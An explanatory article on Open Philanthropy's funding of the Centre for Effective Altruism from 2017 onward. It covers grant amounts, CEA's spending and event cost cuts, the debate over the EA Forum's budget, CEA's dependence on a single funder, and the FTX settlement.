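# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism

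## What are Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, and why did one begin to fund the other?

Effective altruism is a set of ideas about using a substantial part of one's money or working life to do as much good as possible, and a movement of people who try to act on those ideas. Many people in the movement give to global health charities, campaign for farm animals, or work to reduce risks that could kill a large part of humanity, such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

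Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement. It mainly directs money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs much of the movement's shared events and services. It holds the EA Global conferences, helps local organisers hold smaller EAGx conferences, supports university and city groups, runs a discussion website called the EA Forum, and employs a community health team that members can approach about problems with other members. In the year to June 2025, it held its largest EA Global yet, with 1,596 people in London, and supported more than 100 university groups, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). CEA reported 66 core staff at the end of 2025 (Centre for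 Effective Altruism, 2026). Most of Open Philanthropy's money for CEA comes from its Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building program (the Capacity Building team), which funds efforts to bring people into work on reducing catastrophic risks.

### One name, two organisations

Two organisations have been called the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to Giving What We Can, the first was formed in 2011 when two young organisations came together: Giving What We Can itself, which invites people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The new organisation was a registered charity, and over time it became a fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received the money and employed the staff of projects that were not legal entities. One of those projects, which ran the conferences, the groups and the Forum, was also called the Centre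 for Effective Altruism. The board eventually renamed the charity Effective Ventures to end the confusion, and the project kept the old name. Effective Ventures consists of two charities, one British and one American.

In grant records, a grant to the "Effective Ventures Foundation" may be a grant for CEA. A 2017 grant to "CEA" went to an organisation whose projects still included Giving What We Can, which is no longer part of CEA.

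CEA has spent years trying to leave Effective Ventures. In November 2023 the British charity's trustees decided to turn all of its projects into independent organisations, and Effective Ventures announced the plan once it considered its dealings with the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX resolved. In January 2024 CEA expected its own exit to take 12 to 24 months. 80,000 Hours and three smaller projects left between November 2024 and April 2025. CEA absorbed the grantmaking project EA Funds in July 2025, and in early 2026 it was the last project remaining and aimed to leave in early to mid-2026. Its website still described it as an Effective Ventures project in April 2026. However, CEA's *Meet the team*, which includes a chief operating officer who joined in June 2026, lists its own three-person board, and one staff member's biography mentions the spin-out as a past job. The separation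 has therefore probably happened or is very near, although the page gives no date for it.

### The case for the first grant

Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CEA in March 2017. It gave $2.5 million of general support, which CEA could spend on any of its activities. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area and was also a trustee of CEA, investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism* (2017), published that August, gives by far the fullest public account of why the funding began.

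By Open Philanthropy's account, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had a good record of helping the movement grow, its leaders shared Open Philanthropy's aims, and it was short of money. The grant would let CEA hire, raise salaries that Open Philanthropy thought had been low, give more to local groups, spend more on conferences and partly fund a new scheme of grants to individuals. In *Announcing grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), CEA wrote that it expected to pass on about half of the money to other people's projects.

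CEA also expected some of its larger donors to give less because it now needed less, so $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy would leave it only $1.5 million better off that year. Open Philanthropy foresaw some of this reduction but worried about it less than usual, because most of CEA's other funders were individuals whose values it expected to be close to its own. Presumably it would not much mind where they gave the money instead.

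Open Philanthropy based part of its case for funding CEA on an estimate of extra giving, meaning donations nobody would have made if CEA had not existed. By April 2017, members of Giving What We Can had pledged roughly $1.4 billion, and Open Philanthropy guessed that at least $150 million of this would eventually reach effective charities as extra giving. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its whole history, so this works out to at least $30 of extra giving for every dollar spent.

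That ratio depends almost entirely on the step from $1.4 billion to $150 million, which assumes that about 11% of the pledged sum turns into extra giving, after allowing for people who drop out and people who would have given anyway. Open Philanthropy called this a relatively low-end estimate. Beckstead's forecasts for the grant imply that Giving What We Can had about 2,500 members at the time, so $150 million is $60,000 of extra giving per member. In its strategy review of early 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism cited Giving What We Can's own estimate of $15,000 over the lifetime of a pledge. At that rate, 2,500 members would yield $37.5 million, and the ratio would fall from 30 to about 7.5. This suggests that Open Philanthropy's estimate was not especially low, though the comparison is loose, since the first few thousand people to sign may have been richer or more committed than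 those who signed later, and the two estimates may not count the same things.

Even so, CEA's past spending would have paid for itself if only about 0.4% of the pledged money had become extra giving. Open Philanthropy also credited CEA with influencing nearly $23 million in donations, more than four times what CEA had spent, though it is unclear how much of that the donors would have given without CEA.

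Another weakness of the ratio as a reason for a grant is that it describes past results. It averages over years when a small, low-paid staff recruited the people who were probably easiest to persuade, whereas the grant was for more staff at better pay. Open Philanthropy conceded that extra money would probably do somewhat less good per dollar than earlier money had, but did not estimate how much less. The pledged donations would also be spread over whole careers, and the calculation shows no discount for the delay.

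Open Philanthropy highly valued the people CEA had drawn into the movement but did not put a number on that value. Beckstead believed that a large majority of the money and talent had gone to much better projects than it otherwise would have. He based this on a survey in which pledgers said what they would have done with the money, conversations with people who had joined, and a general presumption that thoughtful people who change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments usually change them for the better. That presumption would support almost any organisation that spreads ideas its funder agrees with.

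### Reservations and predictions

Open Philanthropy openly criticised parts of CEA's work. Its staff had attended EA Global in 2015 and 2016 and thought the events could have been better organised and focused too much on prestige and popularity and too little on intellectual content. Open Philanthropy also thought CEA's marketing had at times been too aggressive, and it doubted the value of CEA's research.

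CEA answered each point. It was about to hire a second full-time events employee, because one person had been running three conferences. It had cut back its marketing after complaints about the 2016 conference in San Francisco, but believed it had cut too much, because applications for the 2017 conferences had dropped sharply. It had closed several research projects, including Giving What We Can's own research on charities, and planned to have its remaining researchers work on strategy for the movement and an online guide to its ideas. CEA added that it was putting less weight on growth in numbers. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the grant, whose one explicit calculation was about the number and size of pledges.

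Open Philanthropy meant to follow up on several questions, including how many new pledges CEA had secured, whether its conferences and support for groups had improved, and how many people it had helped to join the movement or achieve more within it. It also wanted to know whether there was compelling evidence that CEA had caused these things, and whether the work funded by this grant had played a significant part. It planned to renew the grant the next year for between $1.25 million and $2.5 million, keeping it below half of CEA's budget, and to produce a significant update annually.

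Beckstead attached probabilities to several outcomes, which is unusual in philanthropy and makes the decision easier to judge afterwards. He gave a 71% chance that Giving What We Can would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members on 1 January 2018, and only a 7% chance that it would have fewer. He gave a 70% chance that he would find EA Global better executed in 2017 than in 2016. He also gave a 60% chance that CEA would show, by November 2017, that giving away copies of the book *Doing Good Better* produced a new pledge for less than $2,000, and a 30% chance that it would show the same for EAGx conferences. The $2,000 threshold was sensible because it in effect tested whether new money could match CEA's historical average of just under $2,000 a member, based on spending of just under $5 million for about 2,500 members.

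No one seems to have publicly scored these predictions. When Open Philanthropy renewed the grant, for £2 million, it said that it now reported lessons from its grants internally and would publish only those that were especially informative or unusually clear. It referred readers to the 2017 case for the reasoning and did not mention how the forecasts had turned out.

### From a written case to a committee

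From 2019 a panel called the Committee for Effective Altruism Support set the size of the grants. Open Philanthropy published little of the committee's reasoning. In *Centre for Effective Altruism*, its page on a $7.5 million grant for general support in February 2021, it wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that the final figure came from the committee's "aggregated judgments". It published neither those judgments nor any estimate of what the money would achieve. A panel guards against one investigator's enthusiasm, but outsiders can't recalculate the amount the way they can for 2017. Later pages are shorter still. Open Philanthropy (2024), on a grant towards the cost of CEA's separation from Effective Ventures, gives only a purpose, an amount and a reference to the previous grant.

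The stated aim of the grants also changed. The 2017 grant was part of work to grow the effective altruism community. At the first renewal, Open Philanthropy described the aim in terms of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risks, and in 2021 in terms of people doing research on humanity's long-run future. Pledges to charity are a poor measure of success at these later aims. Open Philanthropy needed to know whether CEA helped capable people into the careers Open Philanthropy cared about, and it tried to find out in late 2020.

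Eli Rose, who later joined the board of Effective Ventures, and Claire Zabel, who led the grantmaking in this area, surveyed people doing or considering what they called longtermist priority work. In practice, this was mostly work on AI risk, biosecurity or building the movement itself. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the purpose was to make better-informed grants. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to have unusually valuable careers, and offered each $200. Of these, 217 replied, a very high rate for a questionnaire that took perhaps three hours.

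Respondents first named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do, without choosing from a list. Later they rated 34 specific influences, including organisations, authors and local groups, and picked the three that had helped them most. For each rating, Open Philanthropy gave an influence one point if it had helped slightly, three if it had helped and ten if it had helped a lot, and subtracted the same numbers for harm. It also counted how often people mentioned each influence unprompted. Finally, it weighted the answers by its best guess at the value of each respondent's career. The committee that decided CEA's grants helped assign those weights.

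Rose placed CEA in an unranked top group with 80,000 Hours, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. Most of CEA's points came from EA Global and EAGx. CEA came third in the unweighted count of the factors that respondents named as most important. This is perhaps its most persuasive result because respondents answered without prompting, but fewer than 16 of the 217 named it.

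The survey is weak evidence that CEA caused these careers. Open Philanthropy chose people who had already succeeded by its own standards, so the sample mostly excluded people whom a conference had bored or put off, and there was no comparison group of similar people who had never encountered CEA. Respondents had to judge what would have happened otherwise, and they answered under their own names to a body that funds much of their field. Open Philanthropy's own ranking shows how much that can matter. It came first or second when respondents worked from the list and 13th or 15th when they did not, and Rose advised readers to more or less ignore its ranking. The scores also did not account for what each organisation cost, so they do not show whether CEA deserved more money or less.

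Timing is another difficulty. Rose thought that most of the effects in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018. Some of what respondents credited to CEA therefore happened before Open Philanthropy had funded it, while Open Philanthropy's staff were criticizing EA Global.

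## How much money was given, and what did it pay for?

Open Philanthropy gave CEA about $93 million in general support between March 2017 and May 2024. More than three quarters of that came in 2022 or later, and the $26 million it gave in March 2022 exceeded all its general support from the previous five years combined. It gave at least another $1.8 million specifically for the team that supports local groups and for the cost of leaving Effective Ventures.

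The table lists each amount as Open Philanthropy last revised it. If only one of the two Effective Ventures charities received a grant, the table shows which one.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | $2,500,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | $2,688,000 | General support |
| February 2019 | $2,756,250 | General support |
| September 2019 | $1,755,921 | General support and community-building grants |
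| January 2020 | $4,146,795 | General support and community-building grants |
| February 2021 | $7,500,000 | General support (two grants) |
| March 2022 | $26,000,000 | General support (two grants) |
| January 2023 | $4,700,000 | General support (US charity) |
| June 2023 | $11,000,000 | General support (UK charity) |
| November 2023 | $3,342,240 | General support (UK charity) |
| November 2023 | $3,406,887 | General support (US charity) |
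| May 2024 | $23,153,562 | General support (UK charity) |
| **Total** | **$92,949,655** | **General support** |
| October 2023 | $710,042 | Groups team (UK charity) |
| October 2023 | $276,127 | Groups team (US charity) |
| May 2024 | $460,000 | Separation from Effective Ventures (UK charity) |
| September 2024 | $322,536 | Groups team (UK charity) |
| **Total** | **$1,768,705** | **Restricted grants** |

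The restricted total is slightly too low because the table omits the amount of a second grant that Open Philanthropy made to the American charity for separation costs. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs (EVF USA, May 2024)* confirms this grant.

### Why other totals differ

The grants that Open Philanthropy lists under CEA's name total $107.8 million. That total includes $20.3 million for projects that were not CEA's, and it omits the $6.7 million of general support from November 2023, which Open Philanthropy published only on separate pages.

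Most of the $20.3 million is counted here because Effective Ventures once had the same name as CEA. The largest amounts were $8.9 million for a coworking space at Harvard Square, $5.3 million for another coworking space for people working on biosecurity, and $5 million for a discretionary fund in 2018. The rest was for smaller items, including $38,350 to support *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, and $500,000 for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to other projects.

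That fund belongs to EA Funds, which also received a much larger sum through CEA. According to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*, Open Philanthropy gave EA Funds $7.8 million over two years to pass on to other people's projects. EA Funds was still separate from CEA at the time, and the money was not meant for conferences or the Forum.

The best-known grant of this kind paid for Wytham Abbey, a large house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought in April 2022 as a venue for conferences and workshops. Effective Ventures ran the project separately from CEA's events team. The charity's accounts imply that the property cost it about £15 million. After closing the project, Effective Ventures first tried to sell the house at the original price, then asked for much less on its valuers' advice. It wrote off £8.6 million and sold the house for £6 million in November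 2025. Open Philanthropy came to regret the grant. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) lists it among the organisation's lessons and acknowledges that the building, which was easy to mock as a castle, had hurt the reputations of many people who had no part in buying it.

CEA also passed on some of its general support. The grants of September 2019 and January 2020, which totalled $5.9 million, were partly for community-building grants, which CEA awards to the organisers of city and national groups. They belong in the total because choosing and funding those organisers is one of CEA's own programmes, but a total covering only CEA's spending on its own staff and events would exclude part of them.

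Open Philanthropy also revises grant amounts after the award. In October 2024 it listed the May 2024 grant as $8,951,781. By April 2025 the figure was $23,153,562, according to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, May 2024)* (2024). A total calculated in late 2024 would therefore have been about $79 million. Neither funder explained the change, but Open Philanthropy most likely added new money to the existing grant instead of making another one. This would also explain why, in November 2025, its list had no general support for CEA dated later than May 2024, although CEA was still spending more than $20 million a year. If Open Philanthropy kept adding to existing grants, or has made new ones to CEA in 2026, the total is now higher than $93 million.

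Revisions can also lower a grant's amount. Open Philanthropy put the November 2023 grant to the American charity at $3,543,240 in April 2025 but had reduced it to $3,406,887 by August.

The pages for the November 2023 grants refer to earlier support in December 2022, but no grant in the table has that date. Open Philanthropy probably meant the $4.7 million that it dated January 2023. If it meant another grant, the table is missing one.

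### What the money bought

Because general support is not earmarked, nobody can trace Open Philanthropy's dollars to a particular conference or website. The best available guide to how they were spent is the breakdown of CEA's whole budget, which includes money from all donors. Ben West, then CEA's interim chief executive, published the 2023 budget in a fundraising post late that year.

| Programme | 2023 budget | Share |
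|---|---|---|
| Events | $15,383,296 | 49% |
| – EA Global | $9,454,861 | 30% |
| – EAGx | $2,962,240 | 9% |
| – Partner events | $1,922,791 | 6% |
| – Shared events costs | $1,043,404 | 3% |
| Groups | $6,880,936 | 22% |
| Online, including the EA Forum | $2,157,454 | 7% |
| Community health and special projects | $1,420,087 | 5% |
| Communications | $890,945 | 3% |
| Executive office, personnel and other central costs | $4,677,673 | 15% |
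| **Total** | **$31,410,390** | |

CEA budgeted almost a third of the total for EA Global, which takes place on a few weekends a year. The groups budget was mainly for groups outside universities ($4.5 million), with $1.3 million for university groups and $0.9 million for online courses. CEA spent about 20% less than it had budgeted in 2023, so the table, which shows planned spending, probably overstates what most programmes cost.

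West gave examples of what CEA would do with additional donations. One was to fund a paid organiser for Boston, which would cost $110,000 a year. When readers objected that this was a lot for one person, the programme's manager explained that $20,000 was for events and other running costs, and that the remaining $90,000 had to cover taxes and benefits as well as salary. It was also an upper limit, based on the cost of living in San Francisco. Travel grants averaged $1,100 for EA Global and $350 for EAGx, and West thought CEA could usefully spend another $295,000 a year on them.

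The restricted grants are much smaller than these sums. The three for the groups team total $1.3 million, less than a fifth of CEA's 2023 groups budget alone. The latest, Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* (2024), was for £240,000.

### Spending from 2021 to 2025

CEA spent $6.9 million in 2021, roughly $30 million in 2022, and $25.1 million in 2023. The 2022 figure is based on CEA's estimate, in a reply to a reader of West's post, that it would spend $4.8 million to $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022. CEA's spending more than quadrupled in 2022, the year of the $26 million grant.

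Very little of this growth in spending went on staff. The number of employees rose from 24 to 34 between 2021 and 2023, while spending per employee rose from about $290,000 to about $740,000. Much of the increase went on venues, catering and other outside suppliers. CEA held one EA Global in person and no EAGx conferences in 2021, but in 2023 it held three EA Globals and supported around ten EAGx conferences. *Stewardship*, the strategy for 2025 and 2026 by CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, concedes that a staff this small had been unable to improve the quality and cost-effectiveness of CEA's work.

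In 2024 CEA hired more than 20 people but cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%. Staff costs hardly changed in dollars, though they rose from 21% to 28% of the total, so essentially all of the saving came from other costs.

CEA's two reports imply different totals for its spending in 2024. In one, a cut of $5.9 million from $25.1 million leaves $19.2 million. The other, *Building sustainable momentum*, puts 2025 spending at $21.8 million, a 7% increase, which implies about $20.4 million for 2024. Without the Oxford office and EA Funds, which had newly joined CEA, it puts 2025 spending at $20.5 million, up 0.4%, which also implies about $20.4 million for 2024.

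The $1.2 million difference is too large to be a rounding error, and the newly added operations can't explain it because the second comparison excludes them. CEA has not publicly explained it. The first report may have used provisional accounts, or CEA may have changed which costs it counts when it took over administrative work from Effective Ventures. If the later figure is right, the cut in 2024 was about $4.7 million, or 19%, rather than the quarter that CEA announced.

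CEA's spending in 2025 was flat on a like-for-like basis even though it grew from 42 to 66 core staff, 13 of whom transferred from other parts of Effective Ventures. Lower spending on other things offset the extra pay. A good part of CEA's costs fall in Britain. According to Effective Ventures, CEA's activities cost the UK charity £8.1 million in the year to June 2025, before shared overheads. This is presumably why Open Philanthropy so often split its support between the two charities.

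### How EA Global became cheaper

CEA's events team announced in *Update on spending for CEA-run events* that it expected to spend less. The team said this was because FTX had collapsed, Open Philanthropy had less money available (partly because of the stock market), and grantmakers had a growing number of other projects they could fund.

EA Global was the obvious place to save money. Each conference in 2022 and 2023 had cost between $2 million and $3.6 million. Few venues are large enough, and those that are usually require organizers to use their caterers, set a minimum spend and charge high prices for food. EAGx conferences are much cheaper per person, mainly because they are small enough to hold in a university building.

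*Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* describes how the events team saved money. The team stopped serving dinner on Saturday and Sunday, cut back on snacks and negotiated harder, which saved more than $260,000 in Boston without a change of venue. In London, it spent $800,000 on venue and catering for about 1,400 people in 2024, down from $1.7 million for 1,500 people the year before. It also hired someone to do production work that it had been paying a company for. Dropping one of the stages in Boston saved about $55,000, and only a couple of attendees complained that there were too few talks.

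The average cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024, and no EA Global that year cost more than $1.5 million. CEA also raised its default ticket prices. Attendees paid about $675,000 towards the conferences in 2024, up from $282,000, so the net cost per attendee fell further, from $1,900 to $1,300. The net cost per EAGx attendee fell from about $845 to $580.

The quality of EA Global seems not to have declined. Attendees were slightly more willing to recommend it than in 2023, though they made slightly fewer new contacts. Those scores come only from attendees who answered a survey, but the conferences also remained popular. *CEA is growing again* reported 2,943 different people at EA Global in 2025, up 28% from 2,294.

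These savings appear to explain under a third of the $5.9 million that CEA said it had saved in total. CEA said that ticket income covered 4.7% of EA Global's programme costs in 2023 and 16% in 2024, which implies that those costs fell by about $1.8 million, from about $6 million to $4.2 million. Yet CEA credited events, and EA Global in particular, with most of the total saving. The published costs per attendee may leave out some spending that also fell, such as travel grants.

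The episode also shows that CEA had been spending loosely at its peak. Most of these savings required no new idea. CEA halved its London venue and catering bill in a year, for nearly as many people, so it had probably been paying too much before.

### Was the Forum worth $2 million a year?

The Forum takes up a small part of CEA's budget but has attracted the most detailed public argument about value for money. The forecaster Nuño Sempere started that argument with *Brief thoughts on CEA's stewardship of the EA Forum* (2023), in which he complained that a once lean website had become bloated with sidebars, symbols and pinned posts, and was not worth roughly $2 million a year. He admitted that he had not modelled this in depth.

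Sempere developed the argument in the comments on West's fundraising post. He thought the Forum was very valuable but objected to the size of its team. He believed that a Forum costing $500,000 a year could host discussion and criticism just as well, and that the other $1.5 million bought very little or even did harm. The cost-effectiveness estimate that West had offered donors for the Forum covered only the writing of a regular digest of posts. Sempere put the cost of that work at about $11,000 a year and pointed out that it could hardly justify a $2 million budget.

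Sempere concluded that people should not donate to CEA at all. He compared its appeal to the "Washington monument strategy", in which a public body facing cuts threatens its most popular service first. If CEA asked donors to save its best projects while it kept paying for weak ones, a donation to the best projects would in effect protect the weak ones. He thought this happened because managers find it hard to let people go, and he did not accuse West of doing it on purpose.

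West replied that he expected existing donors to keep giving the Forum substantial funding, so it would not take a huge portion of new donations. He also said he would be interested to hear from anyone who wanted to support everything except the Forum. His reply partly answers the worry about where a particular donation would go, but it does not show that the larger team was worth its cost.

Sempere had said he would change his mind if CEA's staff and budget were no larger than before the period of FTX money. CEA replied that it had the same number of staff as at the end of 2022 and was spending less. But FTX money was already flowing in 2022, so 2021 is the fairer baseline. CEA's budget had more than tripled since 2021, which by Sempere's test gave him little reason to change his mind.

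Sarah Cheng, who works on the Forum and was speaking only for herself, gave a fuller defence in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes* (2024). She attributed part of the complaint to taste in design and defended several of the added features. LessWrong, a similar discussion site, had copied some of them, and the directories of people and groups exist nowhere else online. She wrote that the Online Team's highest annual budget had been $2 million. The team also does other work, so the Forum alone cost less than Sempere's first post suggested, though his later comments referred to the whole team.

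CEA has since moved much closer to the figure Sempere proposed. Its Online Team discussed cheaper ways to run the site in *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum*, including one with no new engineering work, but adopted none of them at the time. By mid-2025 the team's budget was about $1.3 million. *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) put the Forum's share at roughly $600,000 plus some overhead, for the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

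So far the smaller team does not seem to have driven people away. About 11,400 people logged in during 2025, 1% more than in 2024, and the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something stayed at about 1,800. This fits Sempere's view that the Forum could manage with much less. However, activity had fallen in the two years before that, and a site can keep running for a while on software that a larger team built.

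## What share of CEA's budget came from Open Philanthropy, and could CEA have relied on it less?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to keep its funding below half of CEA's budget. In 2023 Open Philanthropy's Capacity Building team paid 80% of the budget, as West told prospective donors that November. CEA does not seem to have published a percentage for any other year, so it is unclear when Open Philanthropy's share passed half. It probably had by 2021, when Open Philanthropy gave CEA $7.5 million in general support and CEA spent $6.9 million.

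West did not say whether the 80% referred to CEA's budget of $31.4 million or to its actual spending of $25.1 million. If Open Philanthropy paid 80% of the budget, it gave about $25.1 million, enough to cover all of CEA's spending that year.

### How Open Philanthropy set its share

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's founders, said in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was nervous about providing more than half of an organisation's budget but had never treated half as a firm limit. He said it had already gone above half for many organisations in the movement and sometimes paid 95%. He thought it unhealthy for an organisation to have only one funder, because it then answers to nobody else and has to worry about annoying that funder.

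Karnofsky also described how Open Philanthropy calculates what it calls its "fair share" of an organisation's budget. It estimates how much money in the field could go to the organisation, works out what fraction of that money it controls, and pays roughly that fraction of the budget. If Open Philanthropy controls $80 million of the $100 million available, its fair share is 80%. The calculation does not favour a share near one half, so a funder that follows it will pay for most of an organisation's budget whenever other donors have little to give, even if it is uneasy about doing so.

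At the time, the fair share was often about two thirds, and Karnofsky thought it might fall a lot. Two years later, it was 80% for CEA.

Open Philanthropy can't have applied the rule strictly. If it had paid exactly 80% of CEA's total funding, CEA's budget would have been limited to five times what other donors gave. West expected about $2 million from other established donors in 2024, which would have meant a budget of $10 million. He assumed instead that Open Philanthropy would pay 80% of CEA's planned budget, whether or not CEA raised the rest.

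He expected that budget to be between $28.2 million and $32.2 million. At the low end, Open Philanthropy would contribute $22.6 million and the other established donors $2 million, leaving CEA $3.6 million short. Open Philanthropy's final share would depend on how much of that gap CEA filled.

| 2024 scenario | Gap unfilled | Gap half filled | Gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $22.6m | $22.6m | $22.6m |
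| Everyone else | $2.0m | $3.8m | $5.6m |
| Total | $24.6m | $26.4m | $28.2m |
| Open Philanthropy's share | 92% | 86% | 80% |

None of these outcomes is close to the 2017 ceiling. To cut Open Philanthropy's share of a $28.2 million budget to half, CEA would have needed another $12 million a year from other donors. With only $2 million from them, it would have had to reduce its budget to $4 million to reach the same share, well below what it spent in 2021.

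CEA ended up spending about $20 million in 2024, less than West had hoped to get from Open Philanthropy alone. Spending less meant CEA no longer needed the missing $3.6 million, but it would have made CEA less dependent on Open Philanthropy only if Open Philanthropy's contribution had fallen by a larger percentage than everyone else's.

### Estimates for other years

In August 2024 CEA's chief executive wrote that the majority of its funding came from Open Philanthropy's Capacity Building team, without giving a percentage. CEA's review of 2025 covers spending and staff numbers but does not break down income by funder. No percentage for 2024, 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

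Dividing each year's grants by that year's spending can mislead, because Open Philanthropy gives large sums at irregular intervals, often for work in later years. For general support, this calculation gives 109% in 2021, 87% in 2022, 89% in 2023, 113% in 2024 and zero in 2025. The May 2024 grant was larger than everything CEA spent that year, presumably because part of it was for 2025. Looking at a single grant can instead understate the share. The $11 million that Open Philanthropy gave in June 2023 was only 44% of that year's spending.

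Adding up several years removes most of this problem. Open Philanthropy gave about $79 million in general support between 2021 and 2024, which is 76% of the roughly $104 million CEA spent between 2021 and 2025. Restricted grants raise the share to 79%. They include $990,000 to the American charity for the cost of CEA's separation from Effective Ventures. These percentages assume that the grants paid for exactly those five years, and the figure for 2022 spending is an estimate. Still, the result is close enough to West's 80% to suggest that 2023 was not unusual.

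Effective Ventures' accounts don't show what share of CEA's budget came from Open Philanthropy, because they combine CEA with other projects. Some of the income wasn't for any one project, such as the $11.4 million in general support that Open Philanthropy once gave to Effective Ventures as a whole. The financial year of Effective Ventures' British charity ends in June and that of its American charity ends in December, so their accounts don't cover the same twelve months.

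### The second large funder

For most of 2022, CEA appeared to have another large source of money. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched that February with plans to spend at least $100 million in its first year. It awarded CEA $13.9 million, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). That was nearly half of what CEA spent in 2022. By that August, CEA had received about $450,000 from EA Funds and tens of millions from Open Philanthropy.

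FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Future Fund's leaders resigned and said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. CEA had already listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk in its filings and proposed to manage it with better systems and financial forecasting, though better forecasting would hardly have helped in this case.

Effective Ventures later agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to the total its two charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. The British charity returned $4,246,503 of this, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which leaves about $22.5 million for the American charity to pay. These sums covered all of Effective Ventures' projects, and CEA's part is not public.

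CEA assured donors that new gifts would not go towards the settlement. Effective Ventures said that the settlement money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. Other donors therefore in effect replaced some of what FTX had given. A reader of West's post guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying, and CEA did not name the source in its reply.

The Future Fund would have been a second source of money for CEA, but not a very independent one. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to CEA. The Charity Commission found that two trustees of the British charity had roles in FTX's philanthropy, one as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money, but criticised the charity for having no formal process for identifying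 them. It also noted that new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022.

The fair-share calculation also suggests that the collapse raised Open Philanthropy's share. Suppose Open Philanthropy has two of every three dollars available to an organisation. If half of the other donors' money disappears, its share rises from 67% to 80% without any change in its own giving or its opinion of the organisation. These numbers are only an illustration, but they match the rise from Karnofsky's usual two thirds to the 80% of 2023.

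### Are small donations worth making?

West told donors that their gifts could make CEA less vulnerable to a shock at Open Philanthropy and reduce its conflict of interest when the Forum hosts criticism of its main funder. The gifts would also pay for work that would probably not happen otherwise, such as that of a local organiser in Boston.

One reader of his post thought the argument from independence was very weak. Open Philanthropy would supply between 80% and 92% of the budget whatever small donors did, and the reader saw practically no difference in the risk of a conflict of interest within that range. He suggested that the benefit of other donors grows roughly exponentially until they supply about half the budget, when an organisation could imagine continuing without its main funder. The benefit would be almost imperceptible at 8% and very modest at 20%. Some of the other donors also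 care mainly about catastrophic risks, so their money would do little to broaden CEA's priorities.

He added that earmarking a gift would not help much, since CEA could move its unrestricted money elsewhere. Someone with $1 million who wanted the movement to pay more attention to other causes could achieve more at an organisation with less money. He thought the same might be true of $100,000, and named the careers advice group Probably Good as an example.

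He is right about influence, since CEA would have to keep Open Philanthropy happy at 80% just as much as at 92%. But if Open Philanthropy left, filling the gap would help more than the percentages suggest, because money from everyone else would rise from $2 million to $5.6 million, not far below CEA's entire spending in 2021. An organisation of roughly that size could keep the Forum going and hold some conferences, whereas $2 million would not have covered the 2023 budget of the team that runs the Forum. Donors would have to give the money every year, though, and a one-off appeal does not secure that.

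Another reader pointed out that $3.6 million would pay for a year of Probably Good and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, plus half a year of Giving What We Can. A third objected that this compared CEA's last few projects with all of the other groups' work, most of which would be funded anyway. That objection seems correct, so donors have to compare particular projects. West largely agreed that they should. He thought most people should give because they wanted to see something like the Boston organiser, and he would have been surprised if funder diversity was many donors' main motive.

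Someone else asked whether a different part of Open Philanthropy could pay, and said they would much prefer CEA to get, for example, 50% of its money from the catastrophic risks team and 35% from the global health and wellbeing team. West replied that the global health and wellbeing team had funded a summit on effective giving, but that the catastrophic risks team was willing to pay more to attract talented people. Such a split would have given CEA two sets of grantmakers to satisfy, with different priorities, and would not have protected it from a shock to Good Ventures, which funds both teams' grants.

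Large gifts from outside Open Philanthropy seem to have been rare. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the better-known donors in the field. Longterm Wiki's *General Support for The Events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism* reports that he gave $166,000 for CEA's events team in 2023 and $117,000 in general support in 2025, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Together, these gifts equal just over 1% of what CEA wanted from Open Philanthropy for 2024 alone.

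### Is there enough other money?

Two years after FTX collapsed, a contributor to the EA Forum argued that most of the movement's organisations could not diversify their funding even if they tried. He estimated that Open Philanthropy gave $691 million in 2023 and the movement's other donors gave about $87 million, which puts Open Philanthropy's share at 89%. If the movement's organisations get all their money from these donors, Open Philanthropy's average share of their budgets, weighted by budget size, must also be 89%. A small organisation can find other funders without changing that average much. He thought it basically impossible for organisations with budgets above $5 million to diversify, and CEA's budget is several times that.

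He doubted that ordinary members could make up the difference. If a tenth of about 10,000 members took high-paying jobs in order to donate, they might give $25 million to $50 million a year. He advised looking for new funders over the long term, spending a little less, charging for some services, and otherwise accepting the situation.

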